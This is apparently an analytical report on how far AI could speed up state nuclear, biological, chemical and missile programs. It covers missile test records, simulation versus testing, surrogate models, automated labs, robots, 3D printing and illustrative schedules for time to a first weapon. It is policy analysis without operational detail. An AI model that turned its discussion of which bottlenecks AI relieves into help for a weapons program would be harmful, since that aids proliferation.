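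The falling failure rate does not necessarily show steady learning, because many recent launches were drills with old, proven missiles. Cotton's *Understanding North Korea's Missile Tests*, a CNS analysis from about 2017, found that only two of the 33 Scuds and medium-range Nodongs launched under Kim Jong Un had failed, while newer types were much less reliable. Cotton concluded that the older missiles were launched to train crews.

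The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, shows what can happen when a state skips flight tests. According to *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (Wertz, 2013; updated by the missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis in 2024), North Korea apparently put the missile into service without flying it, which is extremely unusual. When North Korea finally tested it in 2016, only one flight is thought to have succeeded, even though the design came from an existing Soviet submarine missile.

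North Korea also rushed those tests. It had usually waited several months to a year after a failure, but in 2016 it tried again within weeks. 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016) argued that so little time for analysis "will almost guarantee repeated failure." One missile performed well that June, but another broke up within a few hours of that test, and 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016) gave the engineers little chance of understanding why.

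AI could help most in the months between tests. An agent that compares sensor readings with thousands of simulated faults might find the likely cause of a failure in days. But it can only analyse what the sensors recorded, and a missile that explodes early may leave very little data. A ruler may also order the next launch before the analysis is finished.

Iran's satellite launches provide a second record, because a rocket that puts a satellite into orbit needs many of the same technologies as a long-range missile, including powerful engines and stages that separate cleanly. Outrocket's *Iran*, a page on a launch-tracking website, counts 22 orbital launches since 2008, of which nine (41 per cent) succeeded. The Simorgh rocket first flew in 2016 and did not reach orbit until January 2024. The most recent launch in Orbital Radar's *Iran Launches*, in September 2025, failed. Reaching orbit is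 a stricter test than hitting a city, so these figures understate Iran's ability to build missiles. But they show that an experienced program can fail more often than it succeeds when it attempts something new.

North Korea also gets missile data from combat. It has supplied ballistic missiles to Russia for the war in Ukraine, and experts interviewed by Yi (2026), in *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense*, said this data had helped it improve their accuracy. It has not cut back on launches at home. Yi counts 16 ballistic missile launch events in 2026 up to 12 October, compared with six in all of 2025. One event can include several missiles. On 14 March alone, North Korea fired at least ten, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026).

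### How far simulation can replace tests

The American nuclear arsenal is the strongest case for replacing tests with computation. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992 (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). At the height of the Cold War it exploded about one warhead a week in Nevada (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016, *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*). Since 1992 its laboratories have vouched for the warheads through stockpile stewardship, which combines inspections, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulations on some of the world's largest computers. In November 2025, days after President Trump called for nuclear testing to resume, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

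The simulations still depend on the old tests. Scientists adjust a model until it reproduces measured results, then use it for designs close to the ones tested. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) reported that the codes used for the current arsenal still relied heavily on underground test data and were not predictive outside the range of that data. The codes might also become invalid if a weapon's design or manufacture changed, or even if the weapon aged. Computers of the time could not simulate every relevant process from first principles.

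Stewardship also depends less on simulation than people often assume. An earlier chapter, the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, explained in 2002 that the United States never ran enough tests to measure reliability statistically. Even before 1992, it relied on inspecting parts to monitor ageing warheads. Simulation has therefore helped maintain designs that had already worked. The committee opposed adding new designs to the arsenal without testing them. If the country wanted more warheads of a tested design, the main constraint would be its limited capacity to make plutonium cores, so better simulation or new tests would help little.

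American laboratories are still adding physical test equipment. A fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque will expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast, according to nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal story. Its developers expect it to be ready by the end of the decade.

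A state without test data could write or obtain similar software but would have nothing to calibrate it with. Experts who spoke to Losey warned that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and could catch up. That warning makes sense only if those countries cannot already learn from simulation what they would learn from tests. AI agents have become much better at writing scientific software since the National Academies' 2023 assessment, which may reduce the American lead in codes but does not reduce its lead in measurements.

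A new nuclear state needs far fewer tests than the 1,054 the United States conducted. Most of those were for developing new designs, many of which never entered the arsenal. Wertz points out that China needed only six tests in the 1960s to develop both a compact fission warhead and a thermonuclear one. North Korea has also conducted six and says it has both. Its first, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, which fits the long-held American intelligence view that a state can build a compact warhead without testing it but cannot be sure it will work. North Korea probably fixed the problem through later tests. AI might reduce the number needed from six to four or five by helping scientists learn more from each explosion, but nobody has published evidence of this.

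Missile engineers have more published research to draw on than warhead designers, because civilian space programs have released a great deal about rockets and aerodynamics. They can also test a missile without using up fissile material by fitting a dummy warhead. But strong simulation does not prevent failures here either. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Notable Missile Tests* records that an American hypersonic missile, the AGM-183A, had its second successful test in July 2022, after a series of failures. The United States had excellent computers and decades of flight data, but this was a new kind of weapon. Those failures predate today's AI agents, so they are weaker evidence about what a program could achieve now.

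### AI surrogate models and measured speed-ups

Much of the recent gain in simulation comes from surrogate models. Engineers run a slow, detailed simulation many times and train a machine-learning model on the results. The model then estimates the result for new inputs almost immediately. Optimising a design or working out its uncertainties can take thousands to millions of runs, according to the Los Alamos presentation *AI/ML Surrogate-Accelerated Learning and Inference in Nuclear Data Problems* (Khatiwada, 2026). If one run takes ten hours, a million runs would take ten million hours of computing. If 1,000 runs are enough to train a good surrogate, the job would take about 10,000 hours.

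A surrogate is trained on a simulation's output, so it also reproduces the simulation's errors. It can be badly wrong about designs unlike those it was trained on. In a 2025 talk on AI at the weapons laboratories, Bremer listed a shortage of data among the problems and said that surrogates and methods for detecting when they fail needed to improve further. A state with no test data could not calibrate its simulation, so a surrogate would mainly produce uncalibrated results faster.

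Official statements about the benefits are often vague. The Department of Energy's *AI* says that surrogates are "dramatically speeding up" simulations of the arsenal but gives no figure. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American warhead program, gives figures in its *Quarterly Highlights* (2025). It reports that a team working on the W93, a planned warhead for submarine-launched missiles, cut the time needed to model the whole system from six months to six weeks. Individual simulations ran 35 times faster, partly because of new graphics processors. The modelling as a whole became only about four times faster, which is consistent with Amdahl's law if the rest of the work sped up less.

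The team saved four and a half months in a program that will take well over a decade. Designers revise a warhead repeatedly, though, and this model was for the fifth reference design. If each of five revisions saved as much, the total would be almost two years of modelling. How much sooner the warhead would be ready depends on whether modelling or manufacturing was holding it up.

Aires Tide is a cone-shaped vehicle about 11 feet long that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that American laboratories designed, built and tested several versions in five months instead of the usual two years, which is roughly five times faster, and at a fifteenth of the cost. NNSA (2026) says it was seven times faster than "traditional manufacturing." Neither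 announcement explains how the comparison was made, and both organisations have an interest in the project's success.

AI did a substantial part of the design work. According to SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, engineers connected it to their simulation tools, and it ran the models, compared the results and offered a range of designs. That work would otherwise have taken up most of an engineer's time. Much of the rest of the saving came from 3D printing, which produced the whole structure in less than six days. Nobody has published how much of the saving came from each. A state that had the AI but lacked the printer, the special alloy or the supercomputers would save less. The engineers also said that getting several laboratories to share design files was one of their main difficulties. This problem would be worse in a program that keeps its institutes apart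 for secrecy.

The laboratories still tested Aires Tide physically in wind tunnels. In May 2026, two months after the five-month project ended, they also dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet, a much gentler test than re-entry from space. Sandia describes the vehicle as a concept demonstrator and wants it to increase the pace of flight tests. Sandia has perhaps the best simulation tools in the world, yet it is using AI to make physical tests cheaper and more frequent, which suggests that it does not expect to do without them.

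### Whether missile know-how is easier to pass on

Some analysts think missile programs are especially likely to benefit from outside knowledge. *Intangible Threats* (Montiel 2025), an opinion piece by a graduate student, argues that the theory of nuclear weapon design has been widely published, while the engineering of reliable long-range missiles remains closely guarded. Missile development would then gain more than nuclear weapon design from intangible technology transfer, which means passing on technical data or expert assistance instead of hardware. Such a transfer is hard to detect, and the recipient needs it only once. On this view, a capable AI adviser would be most dangerous in missile engineering, because human advisers are scarcest there.

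North Korea's history gives this argument some support. It tried to build an intercontinental missile from each of three Soviet engine designs, and Wertz reports that only the third worked. The effort took three decades. North Korea also sought knowledge abroad. Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists from flying there in 1992, and Ukraine arrested two North Koreans in 2011 who were seeking secret information on rocket engines. An adviser who persuaded the leadership to abandon the second engine earlier might have saved years, if North Korea could have obtained the third sooner.

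But experts still disagree about what North Korea received. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist, thought it had probably imported finished engines, while American officials believed it could make its own. Imported engines would mean that hardware made the difference, and even domestic production would have required precision machine tools, in which North Korea had invested heavily. The Musudan also counts against Montiel's view, since it failed repeatedly despite being based on a proven foreign design. Montiel's own examples include Chinese shipments to Iran of an ingredient for solid rocket fuel, which is a material rather than know-how.

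If missile know-how is closely guarded, less of it appears in the training data of public AI models. These models can infer some of it from the open literature on civilian rockets, and a government can give its own models the records of its past launches. The argument that AI can help is therefore strongest for guidance software and for diagnosing failures, and weakest for engines and heat shields, where someone has to build the part and test whether it survives.

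Montiel proposes that the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of governments that restrict missile exports, should list sensitive expertise alongside equipment. Experts would then need a licence to share it with certain countries. The requirement might have stopped some of the transfers he describes, but it would not cover an answer that a freely downloadable AI model generates on its own.

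### Aircraft, drones and bought missiles

A state can avoid much of this work by buying missiles. In late 1984, during its war with Iraq, Iran sent 13 men to Syria to learn how to operate Scuds. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Milestones*, the first eight missiles arrived from Libya that December with Libyan advisers, and Iran fired one at Iraq in March 1985. North Korea later sold its Nodong to Iran and to Pakistan, which was developing nuclear weapons at the time. Buyers avoid most of the failed launches in the table, but they still need a warhead that fits the missile. Sanctions appear to have reduced the number of North Korea's customers since the 1990s.

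Aircraft were the first means of delivering nuclear weapons and can carry a bomb far too heavy for an early missile. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. A bomb dropped from an aircraft does not have to survive re-entry, but modern air defences may shoot the aircraft down. Chemical weapons can be delivered by less capable aircraft. Syrian forces used ordinary helicopters to drop chlorine on towns that had no air defences.

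Cruise missiles and drones stay within the atmosphere, and much of their performance depends on software, so AI is more useful for them than for ballistic missiles, as the hit rates in Anthropic's drone simulations suggest. Yi reports that North Korea tested cruise missiles on seven occasions in 2026 up to mid-October and claimed that one type had AI-assisted guidance. Nobody outside the country has verified its claims. Most drones are too small to carry a first-generation nuclear warhead, and disseminating biological and chemical agents remains a problem.

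The missile bottleneck therefore matters more for distant targets. North Korea's old and reliable missiles can reach all of South Korea and most of Japan. Experts told Yi that North Korea has not yet shown it can reliably strike the American mainland, and it cannot easily buy or improvise a way to do so. It needs long-range flights with a realistic re-entry. So far it has fired its intercontinental missiles almost straight up, which strains the warhead differently than an attack would.

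## Whether AI can expand physical production itself

A shortage of material limits what AI advice can add to a weapons program only if the advice doesn't also increase the supply. AI could increase the supply by helping a state run its plants better, design better equipment, test processes faster or build factories with fewer workers. Nobody has published measurements of these effects in a weapons program, so the evidence comes from civilian industry.

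### Physical and engineering limits

The table sorts the main obstacles in state programs by whether nature or present technology sets them.

| Field | Physical limit | Engineering limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 | How many machines a plant has, how well they work and how often they fail |
| Plutonium | Radioactive decay takes a fixed time | The size of the reactor and the quality of remote handling |
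| Biology | Organisms need time to grow, and they die or mutate | Contamination and the difficulty of working at larger scale |
| Chemistry | A reaction cannot yield more product than its ingredients contain | Waste, corrosion and impure agent that spoils in storage |
| Missiles | A fuel holds a fixed amount of energy, and re-entry generates intense heat | Unreliable engines, heat shields and guidance |

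AI will not change anything in the middle column, but most of the delays in the historical record came from obstacles in the right-hand column. Obstacles are also easy to misclassify. Before the centrifuge existed, an engineer might have put the size of the Oak Ridge plant in the wrong column.

Even so, knowing how to overcome an engineering limit is only part of the work. A government that knows exactly which corrosion-resistant vessel its plant needs may still have to make or buy one.

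### Running existing plants better

*AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) argued that industrial AI could raise output and cut costs in the production of nuclear material. It noted that ordinary factories already used AI to detect faults and optimise processes, while tools for scientific discovery were at an early stage in nuclear work. All of these tools need data from the machines concerned, which a state accumulates by running a plant for years. A new program has no record of normal operation for the software to learn from.

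One of the best-documented civilian examples is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional automation could not control two of the column's valves, so operators adjusted them by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how engineers trained an AI controller on a simulator, had operators enter its recommendations, and then let it move the valves itself for 35 days in early 2022. The controller is now part of normal operations, and the column uses 40 per cent less steam.

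That large saving is in energy, and Yokogawa, which sells the controller, does not report that the column makes any more product. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* finds that most chemical plants are still moving towards autonomy in small steps because of poor data connections, old equipment and unprepared staff.

Better maintenance would increase output directly. Borouge, a petrochemical company in the United Arab Emirates, expects AI to reduce unplanned downtime by about 20 per cent, according to ChemAnalyst's *Borouge Plc Advances AI Autonomous Operations at Ruwais Facility*. The gain in output would depend on how much time a plant loses to breakdowns. A reduction of that size would raise output by about 2 per cent at a plant that loses 10 per cent of its time, and by 20 per cent at one that loses half.

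The broadest measurement is less encouraging, at least for the first few years. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined two US Census Bureau surveys with records from tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. At first, factories' productivity was 1.33 per cent lower for each additional standard deviation (a measure of how much factories differ) in AI use. A second method, meant to separate cause from correlation, put the loss at about 44 per cent for businesses on the margin of adopting AI, though the researchers do not consider that figure typical. Early adopters that survived the initial drop in productivity later grew faster than other firms.

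About half of the loss at older factories came from abandoning management practices that had worked. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. A weapons program with weak management, like Libya's, could have the same problem. But the surveys cover 2017 and 2021, when industrial AI mostly meant prediction software. Today's AI agents can write much of the code that connects them to a factory's systems, which might shorten the dip in productivity.

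In a more recent, civilian example, the American company Centrus is using AI software from Palantir to expand its uranium enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio. Centrus Energy's *Centrus Partners with Palantir to Drive Cost Savings and Unlock Operational Efficiencies* (2026) reports that the two companies identified nearly $300 million in potential savings in about six weeks and expect to make equipment faster and add capacity sooner. A Centrus manager said in E&E News' *Centrus and Palantir partner on US uranium enrichment*, "Our paper-based processes were too slow."

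The savings are only potential, and the manager was speaking at a Palantir marketing event. Still, his remark suggests that some of the delay in building an enrichment plant comes from cognitive work, such as scheduling, record-keeping and chasing suppliers. AI can shorten that part without operating any machinery.

### Designing better equipment

Better design lowers costs most where engineers' time makes up much of the price. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development, mostly engineers' work, took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending. Administration and sales took another 21 to 22 per cent, and producing and launching the rockets took the remaining 31 to 51 per cent.

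Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, even without better robots. The companies' accounts alone support a smaller saving. If research and administration cost nothing, the companies would still spend a third to a half of what they spend now. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five.

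Pimpale gives some reasons to think AI could expand physical production. Production includes office work such as quality engineering, and the price of a bought component includes its supplier's research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This reasoning works well for specialised instruments made in small numbers, but less well for metal, fuel and buildings. Even for a star tracker, part of the price covers physical tests that someone still has to run.

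A better design mainly benefits the plants and missiles a state builds next. Equipment the state already owns stays the same until workers replace it.

### Automated laboratories

An AI model connected to laboratory robots can run experiments as well as suggest them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, to lower the cost of making a protein without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, and software checked that the robots could carry them out. The robots then mixed the ingredients and measured the results, which GPT-5 used to plan the next batch.

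Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Once GPT-5 had access to the relevant papers and data-analysis tools, it beat the previous best result in three rounds and two months. SynBioBeta reports that the cost fell 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. The mixtures also yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

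This is good evidence that AI can raise the output of a physical process, and newer models would probably plan the experiments better than GPT-5 did. But the task suited automation unusually well. The reactions were small, safe and cheap, the robots could run thousands of them, and scientists could measure the results the same day. In the LabBench test, AI agents usually chose badly when they had to choose a single next experiment from real laboratory records. Choosing well matters much less when a system can make 36,000 attempts, but nobody can test rocket engines that way.

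OpenAI also notes that the project covered only one protein and one production system, that people still had to handle reagents and improve the procedures, and that yields depend on oxygen and the shape of the container. Both change with scale, so a mixture that works in a tiny well may not work in a large vessel. The American and Soviet biological programs ran into contamination and delay at larger volumes, which the Ginkgo project did not attempt.

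SynBioBeta quotes a founder of Ginkgo who expects that as more experiments move to automated laboratories, reagents and other consumables will make up most of the cost. Jones and Tonetti's theory of weak links would predict this.

### Robots and automated factories

Laboratory robots mostly move small amounts of liquid between standard containers. Factories also need machines that can grip, carry and assemble a variety of objects. The hardware for this is old. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and that industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones. These machines lacked a controller that could see and adapt, which AI companies are now trying to supply.

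In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. The model was used in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving.

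Robots are improving quickly but unevenly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Google's new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, up from zero for the earlier model. The success rate rose from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table, and from zero to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

A robot that gets each step right 96 per cent of the time would complete a 20-step job without an error only 44 per cent of the time. It would do better if it could notice its mistakes and try again, provided the mistake had not ruined the part. Sorting brackets is also much easier than machining or assembling precise equipment. As of late 2026, robots can take over some simple factory jobs, but there is no public evidence that they can replace the skilled technicians whom new weapons programs lack.

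### 3D printing and the alarm of 2015

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds an object in layers from a digital file. About a decade ago, some writers expected it to do what others now expect of AI and robots. Montgomery cites a September 2015 Washington Post article about printing guns at home, whose headline continued, "Next it Will be Nuclear Weapons. Really." These writers worried that a state could download a design and print parts that export controls kept it from buying.

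Three years later, American and European specialists at a workshop in Berlin examined this possibility and judged the current risk to be low, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018). For most of the parts they considered, printing did not compete with ordinary manufacturing on cost, speed, safety or performance. One participant said that developing a new printed metal part could take years of research. The same printer did not always produce identical parts, and parts still needed heat treatment and finishing. The participants expected printing to change which skills a manufacturer needs without removing the need for skill.

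Montgomery came to much the same conclusion in 2025 and found no evidence that 3D printing had increased the risk of proliferation. He notes that printed centrifuges give off as much heat as any others, so a building full of them is no harder to detect by its heat. He thinks advanced nuclear states are the most likely to benefit. Aires Tide, the test vehicle that American weapons laboratories printed in less than six days, fits that view.

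3D printing also left states dependent on controlled goods. Export control lists covered some of the strong metals that printers use as powder, including maraging steel and certain titanium and aluminium alloys, and some of the lasers in the machines. Montgomery argued that orders for such powders could alert intelligence agencies, as orders for aluminium tubes once did. He wrote that the printers were not yet under export control, but the United States had already added additive manufacturing items to its control list in September 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*.

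The 2015 prediction has therefore failed so far, but the evidence has gaps. The Berlin workshop said there was little public data on whether states used printing in their nuclear programs, so its low estimate of the risk partly reflects missing information. It also named rocket engines as an exception, because printing suits their complicated internal shapes and several companies were already flying printed parts. According to the Stimson Center, operators of a reactor in Slovenia installed a printed pump part in 2017 that was made without the original drawings.

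AI could reduce some of the work that limited printing, such as designing a part for the printer and finding settings that give consistent results. A state would still need the powder, the printer and the finishing equipment. Those who raised the earlier alarm wrongly treated the digital file as the scarce input, and forecasts about AI can repeat that mistake by treating design as most of the work.

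### The case for an industrial boom

Some researchers expect AI to transform physical production so thoroughly that limits on individual technologies stop mattering. Binder asks what would happen if AI could do all human cognitive work, including controlling robots. Economic growth is slow today partly because a country can manufacture more machines but not more workers. If robots can do the work, factories can produce their own workforce. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

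Binder estimated the speed using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A fully automated economy that reinvested its output could double in size about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The calculation assumes 2017 production methods and no new inventions. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changes the result. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short.

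An AI system in such an economy could make weapons easier to build without knowing anything about them. Concrete, steel, machine tools and electricity would become cheaper along with everything else, including enrichment plants and missile factories. In the formula for complementary inputs, cognitive work would increase the supply of material, so there would be no fixed ceiling. Binder concludes that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, and that even a country with a small population could build a very large arsenal.

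The argument is sound if its main premise is true, but Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI was not close to doing all human cognitive work, and gave no date for when it would be. An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered nine objections to growth of this kind and found most unlikely to be decisive. It called explosive growth plausible but said high confidence was not justified, partly because physical bottlenecks remained an open question.

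### Construction time, energy and suppliers

In Binder's own model, total production would at first take several years to double, because today's economy has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, an online post on the same idea, objected that energy also limits how fast solar-powered factories could copy themselves. Energy is less of an obstacle for a single weapons plant, since a government can give the plant priority over other users.

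Expanding civilian enrichment currently takes years, even with money, legal suppliers and AI. Centrus began its demonstration project under a 2019 contract. In mid-2026 it signed a contract settling the terms of a $900 million government order to expand, and it expects the first new commercial capacity by 2029, according to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026). Urenco, which already runs a large plant in New Mexico, is adding capacity there over two years. A weapons program might build faster because it could skip some of the licensing and would not have to wait for customers, but it would also lack much of the help Centrus gets.

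Making centrifuges takes considerable help. World Nuclear News' *Centrus to restart centrifuge manufacturing, expand capacity* reports that Centrus makes its centrifuges with 14 major suppliers and dozens of smaller ones. American Nuclear Society's *Centrus to expand Oak Ridge facility* reports that the company will invest more than $560 million and create nearly 430 jobs over several years to produce thousands of the machines. Centrus is building a commercial plant, so a small weapons program would need far less. It would still need suppliers, and a program under sanctions could not openly hire dozens of them.

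A boom would probably start in countries that already have advanced AI, robot makers and plenty of capital. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Pimpale expects lower military costs to benefit whichever state leads in AI. The United States and China, the most likely candidates, already have nuclear weapons, so a boom would give them larger or better arsenals. Most rich countries without nuclear weapons could already build them but have chosen not to.

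Poorer and more isolated states might catch up later. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial boom and could win it even after losing the race to develop the most advanced AI. Robots could also spread through ordinary trade. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and expects factories to make tens of millions of robots within a few years of a boom's start. Governments can require a licence for each specialised metal printer, but would find it much harder to keep mass-market robots out of a sanctioned country.

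## Effects on time, cost and the size of an arsenal

Until robots can build whole factories, how much a government gains from AI depends mainly on the materials and facilities it already has. Good advice on weapon design is of little use to a country with no enrichment plant and much more useful to one that already has a stock of enriched uranium.

### What different states lack

A state with no nuclear industry lacks plants, suppliers and trained operators. AI could help it choose a realistic process and avoid a detour like Pakistan's, but workers would still have to build and run the plant. A state new to biological weapons is better placed, because it can buy most of the equipment and grow the material. It would mainly lack experienced staff, whom AI can partly replace.

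States with a civilian nuclear industry may already have the fissile material. Any state with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make such material for weapons, according to an appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium. The 8.6 tonnes it keeps at home, under IAEA safeguards, amount to more than a thousand significant quantities.

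Japan already has plutonium, so it would not have to build a plant to produce it for a bomb. It has shown no sign of wanting one, and inspectors would probably notice if it took the material. A country in this position lacks a weapon design and people who have made a weapon, and AI might partly make up for both. AI might also fill some of the gaps for a country with a large vaccine industry, which has fermenters and microbiologists but probably nobody who has stored or dispersed a biological agent.

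A state with an arsenal already has designs and people who understand them, so its main constraint is more often industrial. Kristensen and Korda report that the American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. They blame poor work by contractors and unrealistic forecasts of costs and requirements. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. AI could improve forecasts and the analysis of failed launches. It would do less about sanctions and the war in Ukraine, which limit the money and factories available to Russia's nuclear forces.

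### Time to a first weapon

Obtaining material and turning it into a weapon often take very different amounts of time. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress that Iran could produce enough fissile material for a bomb in less than two weeks, but would need several more months to make the weapon. A state starting a nuclear program would need years to obtain the material.

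The schedule below uses invented durations to illustrate why this matters for AI. Weapon design runs alongside the work on material, and assembly starts when both are finished.

| Step | Mainly cognitive or physical | Newcomer (months) | State with civilian enrichment (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the enrichment plant | Cognitive | 24 | Already done |
| Build and start the plant | Physical | 48 | Already done |
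| Enrich material for one weapon | Physical | 12 | 2 |
| Design the weapon | Cognitive | 24 | 24 |
| Make the parts and assemble them | Physical | 12 | 12 |
| **Total without AI** | | **96** | **36** |
| **Total if AI halves weapon design** | | **96** | **24** |
| **Total if AI halves both kinds of design** | | **84** | **24** |

An AI system that helps only with weapon design saves the newcomer no time, because the newcomer would still have to wait years for fissile material after finishing the design. It saves the state with civilian enrichment a year, because any delay in weapon design delays that state's whole program.

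If AI also helps to design the plant, the newcomer needs seven years instead of eight, which still gives other governments a long time to react. The state with civilian enrichment needs two years instead of three. If all the design work took no time, the newcomer would still need six years, and the state with civilian enrichment could finish in 14 months.

These results depend on how much of the building work is physical. If AI also cut the time to build and start the plant by a quarter, through better scheduling and faster fault-finding, the newcomer would save a further year and gain more in absolute terms than the state with civilian enrichment. Such a saving is plausible, since a manager at Centrus blamed paper-based processes for some of the delay in expanding its plant. The newcomer would still be six years from a weapon.

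The schedule also assumes that the state with civilian enrichment starts designing its weapon only after deciding to build one. A government that had already quietly finished the design would need only 14 months after the decision, with or without AI. AI would have helped it earlier, by making the design work cheaper and allowing fewer people to do it.

Biological programs spend little time waiting for material, so a larger share of their time goes to developing skills and running trials. Iraq revived its biological program in 1985 and had bombs filled with agent by the end of 1990. Better advice might have helped Iraq make bombs that wasted less of the agent, but it would still have needed further trials.

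### How much of the cost is skilled labour

AI can make a program cheaper by replacing scientists, engineers and administrators, and the saving depends on their share of the budget. In the Manhattan Project, the laboratory that designed the bombs accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost. Of the about 129,000 people the project employed in mid-1944, some 84,500 worked in construction and 40,500 operated plants. Some of the operators were engineers, so skilled cognitive work made up more than 4 per cent of the cost, but clearly less than half.

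Research and engineering take a larger share of spending in a mature program. In the 2024 fiscal year, the NNSA had about $19 billion for weapons work and put roughly a sixth of it under research, technology and engineering. Halving that part would save about 8 per cent of the total. The category is only a rough guide, because it includes supercomputers and large experimental machines, while other parts of the budget also pay for engineers.

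Iraq's small biological program spent around $160,000 per person per year in its last five years. That is far more than an Iraqi scientist earned, so most of the money must have gone to equipment, buildings and supplies.

Skilled labour probably accounts for its largest share of the cost in the small centrifuge plant that Kemp described. If 40 engineers and technicians cost $50,000 each a year, five years of their work would cost $10 million. The plant itself would cost $20 million, so labour would be a third of the total. But an AI system that replaced half of these workers would save only $5 million, a negligible amount for any government.

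Cost shares understate what AI could save, because poor planning also wastes money on buildings and equipment. A plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina is to make the plutonium cores of warheads, and American officials expected it to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the NNSA set the cost of the plant's main building at $23.5 billion. Avoiding a tenth of the increase would save more than $1 billion.

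A shortage of money alone has rarely, if ever, stopped a determined government from building nuclear weapons. Poor countries such as Pakistan and North Korea built them, and oil money was not enough for Libya or Iraq to do so. Sweden is the closest to an exception. Its commanders worried in the 1960s that a bomb would take funds from the conventional forces, but public opposition and the protection Sweden expected from the United States also weighed against building one. If AI made cognitive work cheaper, it would therefore make little difference to whether most states can afford a first weapon.

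Money matters more once a state has an arsenal, because its weapons projects compete for funding. A state also cannot always hire enough skilled people, whatever it can pay. Even at Savannah River, officials had trouble hiring qualified design engineers. An AI system that did part of these engineers' work might be worth far more to the project than their salaries.

### American plutonium production

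The American effort to make those plutonium cores, known as pits, shows how slowly production can grow even in a country with plenty of knowledge and money. The United States made more than a thousand pits a year at Rocky Flats in Colorado until 1989, when production stopped after an FBI raid. Since 2018 it has planned to make 80 a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, judged that the effort was probably the NNSA's largest investment in weapons production infrastructure to date.

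Plutonium supply is not limiting the program. SIPRI's yearbook puts the plutonium in American weapons, or available for them, at 38.4 tonnes, or 4,800 significant quantities, although much of it is inside existing warheads. Los Alamos also has people and records going back to 1945, and its parent agency has some of the best computers in the world.

Pit output is nevertheless small. *The Washington Times* (2025) reported that the law required at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and that the NNSA would not say whether it had met the requirement. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a congressional committee that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*.

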